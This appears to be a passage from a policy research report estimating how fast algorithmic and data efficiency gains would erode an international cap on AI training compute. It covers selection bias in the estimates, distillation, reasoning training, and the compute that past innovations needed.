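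Shah and Scher disagreed more fundamentally about how to treat reasoning models. Shah regards training compute as a stand-in for the cost of obtaining a capability. Reasoning models shift some of that cost from training to use, so a comparison that counts only training exaggerates the progress. Scher replied that running a model is usually cheap compared with the harm it could do, citing research in which AI-written exploits for security flaws cost about $24 per success. Shah answered that running costs do matter for the hardest tasks of real economic value.

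Scher's way of counting is the relevant one for a training-compute cap, because such a cap doesn't limit inference compute. The gain still shortens the time the cap stays effective, even if the total cost of using the model has hardly fallen.

### Are all laboratories equally efficient?

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises what may be the most serious objection. The q terms in *Algorithmic progress in language models* depend only on the date, which assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. In reality, some laboratories have better methods than others, and laboratories may choose how much data to use based on how good their methods are.

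Suppose laboratories with excellent methods feel less need to collect huge datasets. Their models do well with little data, so the fitted formula understates the effect of data. Some improvements that came from larger datasets are then counted as progress over time, which makes the estimated rate of progress too high. If the laboratories with the best methods instead have the largest datasets, the estimate is too low.

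Whitfill ran simulations in which the true rate of progress was 45% a year. The standard approach gave an estimate of 93% when the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of data was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5.

Whitfill roughly estimated the actual error by comparing values of β, the exponent that describes how much additional data helps. β was about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the algorithms stay the same, but about 0.04 in the fit to historical models. The rate of progress equals the time trend divided by β, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high on a logarithmic scale. Correcting this would reduce progress from 3-fold a year to about 1.13-fold, and a cap with a margin of 10 would then last 19 years instead of two.

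Whitfill presents this only as a first pass, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The original paper attributes its low exponent to the scale of the language models in its data. But Anson Ho, its lead author, writes in Epoch AI's newsletter that the objection is potentially devastating.

The data from Mertens offer a partial answer, because that analysis allows each major developer its own level of efficiency and still finds a 7.5-fold gain across the field between early 2023 and late 2024. Measured from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last, this is about 3.5-fold a year, close to the usual figure and far from 1.13. But the adjustment removes only lasting differences between developers. Two models from the same company can differ more than 40-fold in efficiency, and the company may take that into account when deciding how large to make each one.

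Mertens's results also show that the rate depends heavily on which models are compared. For the average model, the compute needed fell 3.5-fold a year. The least compute that a major developer needed for a modest score fell 50-fold, or at least 6-fold a year. With small developers included, it fell 8,000-fold, or more than 60-fold a year.

### Falling prices as a check

The price of using AI provides evidence of efficiency gains that does not depend on secret training figures. If developers can get the same performance out of smaller models, those models should also be cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Cheaper chips and stronger competition explain part of that fall. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the paper looked only at open models and divided by the fall in hardware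 prices, which left a fall of about 3-fold a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists this figure beside the eight-month halving time for pre-training and a guess of about 4-fold a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. These numbers measure different things, even though they look similar. For instance, a company can train a small model for an unusually long time to make it cheaper to run, but this doesn't save any training compute.

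Prices per token have fallen much faster, by a weighted average of 82-fold a year in MIRI's calculation and 40-fold in a figure cited by OpenAI. But newer models often generate many more tokens to answer the same question, as the Qwen comparison showed, so these figures overstate the fall in the cost of an answer. MIRI treats the price evidence as a small reason to favour rates below its main results of 16- to 60-fold.

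### The forecasts for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later, the least training compute needed for a score of 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. Shah responded with a forecast of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold fall, and a narrower interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

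The two forecasts are surprisingly close, given how sharply Shah had criticised the method. A fall of only 3-fold would have put the required compute at about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, outside Shah's interval. He added that falling compute for a fixed index score probably overstates the kind of catch-up progress he cares about.

Neither forecast can now be scored from the public leaderboard, because Artificial Analysis has changed the index several times. According to the technology news site The Decoder, version 4.0 lowered the best score from 73 to 50. No model then available reached 65 on that version, although DeepSeek's model had done so on the old one. VentureBeat reports that the new version also dropped the MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench tests.

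In June 2026, version 4.1 shifted the index further towards tasks that models carry out as agents. It upgraded three tests, removed one and gave the rest new weights (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A smaller revision in August moved most scores by less than a point, and Artificial Analysis has since introduced version 5, which has nine tests. Sebastian Raschka, who publishes comparisons of language models, warns that differences between scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

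Resolving the forecasts requires running the ten original tests on the small models of 2026 and estimating each model's training compute. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, so the clearest public test of the fast estimates remains undecided.

### Estimates from 2026

In February 2026, Epoch AI's best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. The older figure of 3-fold covers only pre-training, which is one reason to estimate a faster fall. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training improved early reasoning models on some science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as a 10-fold increase in compute would have. Anthropic has informally estimated that post-training contributes 3-fold a year. Multiplying the pre-training and post-training figures gives 9-fold, but Anthropic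 published no reasoning for its estimate, and the two gains may not simply multiply.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) gives a newer and lower estimate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli combined four earlier estimates, one from the price of inference and three from training. The paper is about how much research work AI systems could do with a fixed supply of chips, so the efficiency of running models matters most to its argument, and its estimate is a less direct guide to training than Epoch AI's. Tadepalli also notes that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

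The practical consequences for a cap with a margin of 10 are as follows:

| Source | Yearly fall in required compute | Range | Lifetime of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 2.1 years (0.6 to 5.7) |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 1.3 years (0.6 or longer) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 | 1.8 years (0.6 to 3.3) |
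| MIRI, overall judgement | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 0.8 years (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 1.0 year (0.6 to 3.3) |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 | 2.5 years (1.1 to 5.7) |

Some of these ranges are 95% intervals, some are 80% intervals and some reflect a researcher's judgement, so their widths are not strictly comparable. Because several of the estimates share data and authors, their agreement on "several times a year" is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent studies would be.

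For capabilities that some model already has, a value near 10 seems most reasonable. The estimates around 3 either leave out post-training or depend on only a few models, and even Shah expected a faster fall. The estimates above 20 depend on short periods and a handful of models trained with unusually little compute. Still, a government could not rule out 3, and if 3 were correct, planning for 10 would lead it to lower its cap much faster than necessary.

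The rate also varies with the capability. The shared gain that Mertens found is about 4.4-fold a year on a set of hard mathematics problems and 3.5-fold on general exam questions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that mathematical reasoning kept improving for a given amount of pre-training compute, while the best attainable scores on four of its six benchmarks stayed close to predictions based on older models.

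## Whether the measured gains would be available under a cap

The yearly rates in the previous section come from a period when the largest training runs kept growing. A developer under a cap has to keep its runs the same size year after year, and the argument for lowering the cap depends on this developer getting the same efficiency gains anyway. The developer might not get them, because some innovations help mainly in large runs, and many small models perform well because a larger model helped train them. But much of the recent gain comes from better data and from longer computation when the model is used, and a training-compute cap restricts neither.

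### Innovations that pay off more in large runs

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which would make methods about 22,000 times more efficient over that time. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which innovations produced this gain. In their tests on small models, most changes to the Transformer's components each saved less than a factor of two, and all the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, gave only the 7.9-fold gain mentioned earlier. Published estimates for improvements they did not test, such as cleaner datasets, raise the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

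Their explanation is that a few innovations are scale-dependent, which means that the efficiency gain grows with the amount of training compute. To test this, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each family:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here 1.9 is their estimate of the error that no amount of compute can remove, and a larger α means that loss falls faster as compute grows. They found an α of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. Setting the two losses equal shows how the gain from switching depends on the LSTM's compute C:

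f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss that very small runs can reach and 29-fold at a lower loss. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold. A Transformer with older components had an α of 0.089, close to the modern value, so later refinements to the design seem to save about the same proportion of compute in runs of any size.

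The other scale-dependent innovation concerns how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Influential advice from 2020 recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. In 2022, researchers showed that the number of parameters and the amount of data should grow at the same rate. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, this correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, but by 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. These calculated savings assume that developers had followed the old advice, which is unclear for many models.

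For a typical notable model of 2023, which they put at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the whole reconstruction is

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (division of compute) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

Because the factors multiply, their shares are measured in logarithms, and the first two make up 88% of the total. The result corresponds to a 2.1-fold gain a year, compared with 2.8-fold in the original estimate. Better data, among other things, might account for the rest.

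If these figures are right, a developer whose compute never grew would have missed most of the steady improvement. Even if the factor of 2.6 for everything else all came between 2017 and 2023, it amounts to only 17% a year, and a cap with a margin of 10 would last more than 14 years at that rate. Forethought draws a similar conclusion from an earlier version of the paper, which put the gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold along the historical path of growing compute, but only 155-fold with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers. Forethought therefore expects a hard cap to work better than MIRI did when it assumed a 3-fold yearly fall.

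That inference depends on where the cap is, however. A run of 10^18 FLOP is a millionth of what MIRI's draft would allow. Scale-dependent innovations give smaller gains than the historical average in runs that small, but larger gains in runs bigger than those of the time. Extending the fitted curves to 10^24 FLOP gives a gain of about 1,200-fold for the switch to Transformers, instead of 352-fold. If a cap of 10^24 FLOP had been in force before the Transformer, that one invention would have used up a margin of 1,000. The years after it would have brought much smaller gains, which a government could easily mistake for a sign of safety.

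### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments stayed below about 10^18 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by at least four powers of ten. Over that range, small errors in the exponent α change the estimate greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the curve fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the estimated total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The share due to scale-dependent innovations is more stable. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the paper, reported a share of 91% when it announced an earlier version, which extrapolated to 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI adds that scale dependence may itself change with scale, which only larger experiments could reveal.

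The paper also covers a limited set of innovations. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a critical reply to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, counts more than 40 innovations in recent Chinese models and elsewhere, against the six Gundlach and colleagues tested. One of them, a training method called Muon, is said to give about a 2-fold saving on its own. One of the paper's researchers answered that the work covers only the period up to mid-2023, so later inventions are outside its scope. That is a fair defence, but it leaves the years since then largely unmeasured.

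*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the gain from better learning algorithms since 2018, excluding the Transformer, at less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year, even with some allowance for omitted tricks. This is a rough personal estimate, but it suggests that counting more tricks would not necessarily restore a rate of 3-fold a year.

Mixture-of-experts models, which save computation by using only some of their parameters on each token, are a harder case. Gundlach and colleagues count this as a constant 2-fold gain. Forethought cites two other papers that found a gain growing with compute, one estimating 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10^20. The estimates conflict, but both are for amounts of compute far below 10^24 FLOP, so a developer under MIRI's cap could gain considerably from a scale-dependent innovation like this one.

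### Why the baseline changes the rate

Scale dependence also explains why Gundlach and colleagues' series of increasingly large models seems to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers. The models are all mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in training compute, so the algorithm doesn't change within the series. Their advantage over an LSTM grows with size, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at about twofold.

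*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a simpler illustration. Suppose Transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018, and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. If a developer switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only bought more chips, a statistical model that attributes efficiency gains to the passing of time would still count the further tenfold gain as algorithmic progress.

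The developer would not get that tenfold gain under a cap, because its compute would not grow. Its gain over the best methods available when the cap took effect would be zero until somebody found a better method or better data.

This objection applies mainly to the older estimates. The familiar figure of 3-fold a year comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, a period that includes the switch to Transformers and the correction in how to divide compute. The faster estimates by MIRI and by Ho and colleagues use more recent models, nearly all of them Transformers, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain much of the gains they found. Other scale-dependent innovations, such as mixture-of-experts designs, might explain more. But Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale. Sam McCandlish's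 statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP supports the same conclusion.

### Better data

Epoch AI considers better data the more likely explanation for that recent progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved 10-fold a year, the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs don't differ enough to make that plausible. The data changed much more, as developers moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 but is much stronger.

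Companies are willing to spend billions on data, which suggests that it works, but a regulator can't infer from that spending how much compute the data saves. Some of the saving may also be limited to the skills that benchmarks test. Epoch AI is not fully convinced by the numbers either, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

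An experiment published in September 2026 measured the two contributions separately. The researchers picked a representative public model recipe and a representative public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using combinations of the two. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the oldest dataset consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest dataset was much larger, and its pages were chosen with the help of a program that predicts which pages will improve a model. The researchers compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

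At 10^19 FLOP of training compute, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a 12.0-fold compute saving, and switching from the old recipe to the new one gave a 3.7-fold saving. Changing both together gave a saving of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the two separate savings would give about 44-fold, so the gains overlap.

This is close to a controlled test of a cap, because the old and new methods use the same amount of compute, but that amount is only 1/100,000 of MIRI's cap. Larger runs might gain less from filtering, since larger models have more capacity to absorb mediocre text. Forethought cites a paper which found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although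 the best new one was reportedly 10 times as efficient.

Other limitations of the experiment make its rate too low. It left out post-training, synthetic data and the examples that companies pay experts to write. Many improvements to model design also keep very large runs from breaking down, a benefit that doesn't show up in small ones. The ten benchmarks reward general knowledge of English text, so a test of programming might have given quite different results.

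A cheap modern reproduction of GPT-2 gives a similar rate. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote a small program called nanochat that trains a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes this 600-fold fall to cheaper hardware (6-fold), better use of the hardware (2.5-fold), better learning algorithms (5-fold) and better data (8-fold). Only the last two reduce the number of operations needed for training. Together they come to 40-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. However, the breakdown is a guess, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

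Training data sometimes affects a model's efficiency more than its release date does. According to the critical reply mentioned above, Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, matched the score of two 2023 model families on a test of everyday reasoning while using roughly a tenth of their compute. Another participant in the ensuing discussion noted that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as many books. DeepMind may also have had better methods that it did not publish.

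How much of the measured progress would continue under a cap depends on whether it came from better data or larger scale. An expert who writes chemistry problems for a training set uses no FLOP, and a better dataset helps a model of fixed size. If data is the main source of progress, most of the measured rate will continue under a cap until developers run out of ways to improve their data. The web is finite, and most of the datasets in the 2026 experiment were different selections from the same archive of web pages. It is unclear whether synthetic data could sustain progress once developers can no longer improve their web data.

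### Equal compute, five years apart

At least one pair of well-known models can be compared at about the same training compute, on a scale relevant to actual proposals. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and gpt-oss-20b in 2025, and training each took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Both would have been legal under a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b divided that compute very differently between parameters and training tokens. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active for any one token. By the rule of thumb for training compute, 3 × 10^23 FLOP is enough to train GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, or gpt-oss-20b on about 14 trillion.

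The newer model does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. Epoch AI calculates that better methods were worth a 2- to 5-fold increase in compute each year, based on how scores rose with compute among OpenAI's earlier models. Over five years, that compounds to between 32-fold and about 3,000-fold. A developer who never exceeded GPT-3's compute could therefore still have benefited from a good deal of progress.

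Ho and colleagues' comparison of models with nearly equal compute also suggests a high rate. The median gain was 0.4 capability units a year, equivalent to about an 11-fold annual efficiency gain under their estimate of the slope. But the individual results were so scattered that the median is weak evidence by itself.

The gpt-oss comparison is the better evidence, although it relies on a single benchmark of a kind that developers had long been training for. The more serious problem is that OpenAI developed gpt-oss-20b when no cap was in force. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* says that OpenAI used large-scale distillation and reinforcement learning. The teachers were presumably OpenAI's stronger models, which were available because nobody had limited their training compute.

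### Distillation and its teachers

Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. When researchers measure progress, they normally count only the compute used to train the smaller model and leave out the compute used to train the teacher, which makes distillation look like a large gain in efficiency. The saving is real for a developer with access to a teacher. But according to Epoch AI, if the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation can only help others match the resulting model with less compute. It doesn't let anyone build a better model with 10^25 FLOP.

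Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that the saving from distillation is several-fold for a broad range of capabilities and much larger for narrow ones. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained existing Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of R1, its reasoning model, the saving was also several-fold on a test of difficult science questions and more than a hundredfold on a set of competition mathematics problems. Ai2's Olmo 3 outperformed comparable open models with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method.

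The saving shrinks as the student gets smaller. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students. A student model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, one with 7 billion solved 55.5%, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%. If all of these students started from models trained on 18 trillion tokens, as Qwen2.5-72B was, the 7-billion version would have needed about 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP and the 14-billion version, the next size up, about 1.5 × 10^24. The 7-billion student is therefore the largest of these that anyone could train from scratch under MIRI's cap. A mixture-of-experts design would probably do better with the same compute, as gpt-oss-20b suggests.

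A cap that everyone observed would stop the supply of new and larger teacher models, but the existing ones would remain unless governments also withdrew them. Even withdrawal might not prevent distillation, because anyone who had saved a strong model's outputs could still train on them. Distillation needs little data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that much text fits on an ordinary memory stick.

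Companies can slow competitors' catching up through distillation by withholding their best models. Distillation also doesn't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own trial and error, and distilled models tend to be weaker outside the benchmarks their developers had in mind. Some abilities of today's strongest models may therefore not reach models within the cap quickly.

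Distillation also doesn't require a teacher larger than its student. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* mentions distillation from longer thinking to shorter thinking. A developer could let a model trained within the cap work on each problem for a long time, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model to reach them faster. If the cap counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the EU AI Act does for its threshold, generating these answers would use up part of the allowance. Otherwise it would not count toward the cap, and developers could repeat the process for as long as each new model was better than the last.

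### Reasoning training

Models that do this kind of extended thinking come from a recent improvement in methods. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach a finished language model to work through a problem in many steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measures the gain by comparing a reasoning model with the ordinary model that probably served as its base. The researchers fitted a curve to show how the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models rise with pre-training compute, then used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to match the reasoning model.

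OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its compute to match o1 on difficult science questions. Across several tests and two companies' models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with 10 in the middle. The extra training most likely added less than 20% to the base model's training compute.

Part of the gain comes from training, and the rest from longer answers. The two can be separated for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because it can run with or without extended thinking. Each contributed about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so a 10-fold total would be about 3-fold from each. Extended thinking made the answers 10 to 20 times as long. These figures assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially its predecessor plus reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

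A developer under a training-compute cap can keep both halves. The training half fits within the limit if the developer makes the base model slightly smaller, and the inference half uses compute that the cap doesn't count.

Reasoning training may work less well at small scales. Forethought argues that a model has to solve some problems before reinforcement learning can reward it for doing so, and that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones, though it says conclusive evidence is lacking. If reasoning training does require a minimum scale, that would matter for a very low cap, but probably not for one of 10^24 FLOP, since gpt-oss-20b works as a reasoning model and took less than a third of that compute to train.

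The gain also varies between tasks. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and OpenAI found little benefit for personal writing. Mathematics and programming benefited much more, probably because a computer can check the answers.

However, this first 10-fold step has already happened. Developers would have reasoning training on the day a new cap took effect, so the formula for the cap's lifetime should use an estimate of the compute needed for the forbidden capability that includes it. Only further improvements would then shorten the cap's life. An estimate of g from 2023 to 2025 includes this step, so projecting that estimate forward assumes that an equally valuable improvement will arrive every few years.

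### The rate a cap would face

The evidence closest to a fixed amount of compute gives these rates:

| Evidence | Yearly gain | Main reason it may mislead | Lifetime with a margin of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-independent changes, Gundlach and colleagues | about 1.2-fold | Leaves out better data and everything after mid-2023 | 14 years |
| Public datasets and recipes, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57-fold | Very small runs, no post-training | 5.1 years |
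| nanochat against GPT-2 | about 1.7-fold | Very small model, guessed breakdown | 4.4 years |
| gpt-oss-20b against GPT-3 | 2- to 5-fold | Includes distillation and the step to reasoning | 1.4 to 3.3 years |

If the cap is meant to stop developers from reproducing what existing models can do, there is little reason to expect catch-up to be much slower than measured. The teacher models or their outputs would still exist, the reasoning methods are public, and better data would keep helping. The gpt-oss comparison gives a cautious lower range for this case, and Epoch AI's best guess of 10-fold a year remains plausible for a while.

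For a capability that no model has yet, developers would have no teacher model, and they could no longer get growing benefits from old innovations by training larger models. Efficiency gains of 1.5-fold to 3-fold a year seem a reasonable guess, and would use up a 100-fold margin in 4 to 11 years. The headline rates are probably too high for this purpose, and the rates from small experiments are probably too low because those experiments omit post-training and companies' private data. The larger risk is that gains come faster than this, since a single advance in design as large as the Transformer could use up the whole margin at once. The guess also assumes that developers would keep finding new ideas at the usual pace under a cap, though they found the old ones while their compute was growing.

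## Whether a cap would slow the research that weakens it

Researchers need compute to find better training methods, because they usually have to train models to see whether an idea works. A cap might therefore slow the progress that weakens it. The size of the slowdown depends on which compute a government limits, and a cap on single training runs affects little of what researchers use.

### Single runs, total compute and hardware

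Under a cap on single runs, such as the 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft agreement, a developer may still do any number of smaller runs. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second. A company with 100,000 of them could complete a run at MIRI's cap in under three hours at full speed, or about 3,000 such runs a year. Experiments already use most of the compute that AI companies pay for, according to Epoch AI. Banning very large runs would free the chips used for them for more experiments, so the cap could even speed up research into small, efficient models.

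Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, considers two stricter kinds of limit. The first limits the total operations a developer performs in a given period, for example to 10^21 FLOP a month, which one H100 at full speed would reach in 12 days. Governments could enforce this by allocating time on a central cloud or by requiring chips that count their own operations. The second limits hardware, for example to five H100s per developer, and governments could enforce it with a chip registry and location checks. A hardware limit still allows a lot of computation over time, since eight H100s at full speed perform about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year.

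Both of these would slow research more than a cap on single runs, but they would also affect everyone who uses AI, because the same chips run finished models.

### What past discoveries cost

To see how much research such limits would have prevented, Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier versions. For each one, Barnett went back to the paper that introduced it, estimated the compute for every model trained in that paper, and added up the results. Barnett also recorded the speed of the hardware where the paper gave it. The costs vary enormously:

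| Innovation | Purpose | Total compute | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | New model design | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | less than 0.1 |
| ZeRO (2019) | Splits the parameters and other values that training keeps in memory across many chips | negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up part of the Transformer's calculations | 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Better division of compute between parameters and data | 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP | not reported |
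| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP | not reported |

Eight H100s at full speed could repeat all the experiments in the original Transformer paper in about an hour and a half. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute. Most of these nine are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers can check them with a few training steps instead of a whole run. Testing some of them may still require many chips at once, because they are methods for coordinating a large cluster.

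Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute limits. About half could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

The totals in Barnett's list can also be used to count innovations at the levels in MIRI's draft. The last column leaves out the thirteen innovations that are mathematically equivalent to what they replaced. These mostly save time or memory instead of operations, so they do little to weaken a cap counted in FLOP.

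| Limit on total compute per innovation | All 36 innovations | The 23 that change the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^21 FLOP (about GPT-2) | 21 | 9 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 | 12 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | 16 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 | 23 |

MIRI's cap would not have blocked the original research behind any of the 36 innovations, even if it had applied to the combined compute of all of a paper's experiments. A cap at GPT-2's level would have been more effective than the headline figure of one half suggests. It would have blocked 14 of the 23 innovations that matter most for a cap, and all eight innovations from 2024. The result for eight H100s doesn't cover recent work, because hardware figures exist for only 23 of the 36 innovations and for none from 2024.

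Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the total compute used per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold a year. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks limits at those levels may then slow progress. But the trends describe what researchers used, and they may have used more compute simply because they had more. Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the growth.

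Barnett's method leaves out some of the compute needed to develop an innovation. Published papers seldom report failed experiments, and other researchers often have to confirm at a larger scale that an innovation works. The totals also exclude the earlier research on which each paper built. These omissions matter less for a cap near 10^24 FLOP than for a very strict one. If every innovation had needed ten times the compute Barnett counted, 29 of the 36 would still have used less than 10^24 FLOP.

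The list has two further gaps that are harder to correct for. It covers only pre-training, not reasoning training, and it omits innovations that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept secret. Those innovations may have needed much larger experiments.

A shortage of compute would also change how people do research. Barnett expects that researchers with little compute would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner, so past compute use overstates how much they need. They might also turn to innovations that take little compute to develop and help small models most, which would weaken a cap that limits everyone to small models.

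### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues are less pessimistic about compute limits, which they think could slow algorithmic progress substantially. If an innovation is scale-dependent, researchers limited to small experiments may see a modest benefit and abandon it. Some innovations might even make small models worse and large ones better. Limits on compute would then prevent people from discovering the largest gains as well as from using them.

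Without large experiments, a laboratory can't tell which ideas are worth keeping. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Epoch AI adds that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, even though someone could have had the idea then.

Of the two most important innovations in Gundlach and colleagues' own analysis, the Chinchilla correction supports this argument better than the Transformer does. The Transformer accounts for 72% of the efficiency gain they reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale, but it was one of the discoveries on Barnett's list that took the least compute. Its advantage over LSTMs was already large in the small runs of 2017. The benefit of the Chinchilla correction is easy to overlook in small runs, and the researchers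 who established it used about 50 times GPT-2's training compute.

The disagreement is therefore about very strict limits on total compute. Barnett's count suggests that much useful research would continue on a budget like GPT-2's, while Gundlach and colleagues' argument suggests that researchers would miss some of the most valuable results. Neither paper can show how valuable the missed results would be, because Barnett counts every innovation equally.

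For a cap on single runs, the two findings hardly conflict. An innovation that helps only above 10^24 FLOP is of no use to a developer who stays below that level, so its discovery would not weaken the cap. If an innovation helps at 10^24 FLOP, developers can detect the benefit in a run of that size, which they may conduct as often as they can afford. Undiscovered large-scale gains become important only if someone trains a larger model in secret or governments later raise the cap. If governments raise it, several years of delayed discoveries could arrive in quick succession.

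Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. This is a guess, but it helps show how much is at stake. On a logarithmic scale, halving the rate turns a 10-fold yearly efficiency gain into a 3.2-fold one, and a 3-fold gain into a 1.7-fold one. Any given margin would then last twice as long, which is a worthwhile delay, but the cap would still eventually stop binding.

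### Laboratories that are short of compute

Chinese AI companies have worked for years with far less compute than their American competitors, partly because of US export controls. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much compute, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

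Despite this, Epoch AI finds that the Chinese companies' best models have trailed the American frontier by only seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights, many of which are Chinese, have been about four months behind the best closed ones. These comparisons use public models, so they understate the lag if American companies have stronger unreleased models.

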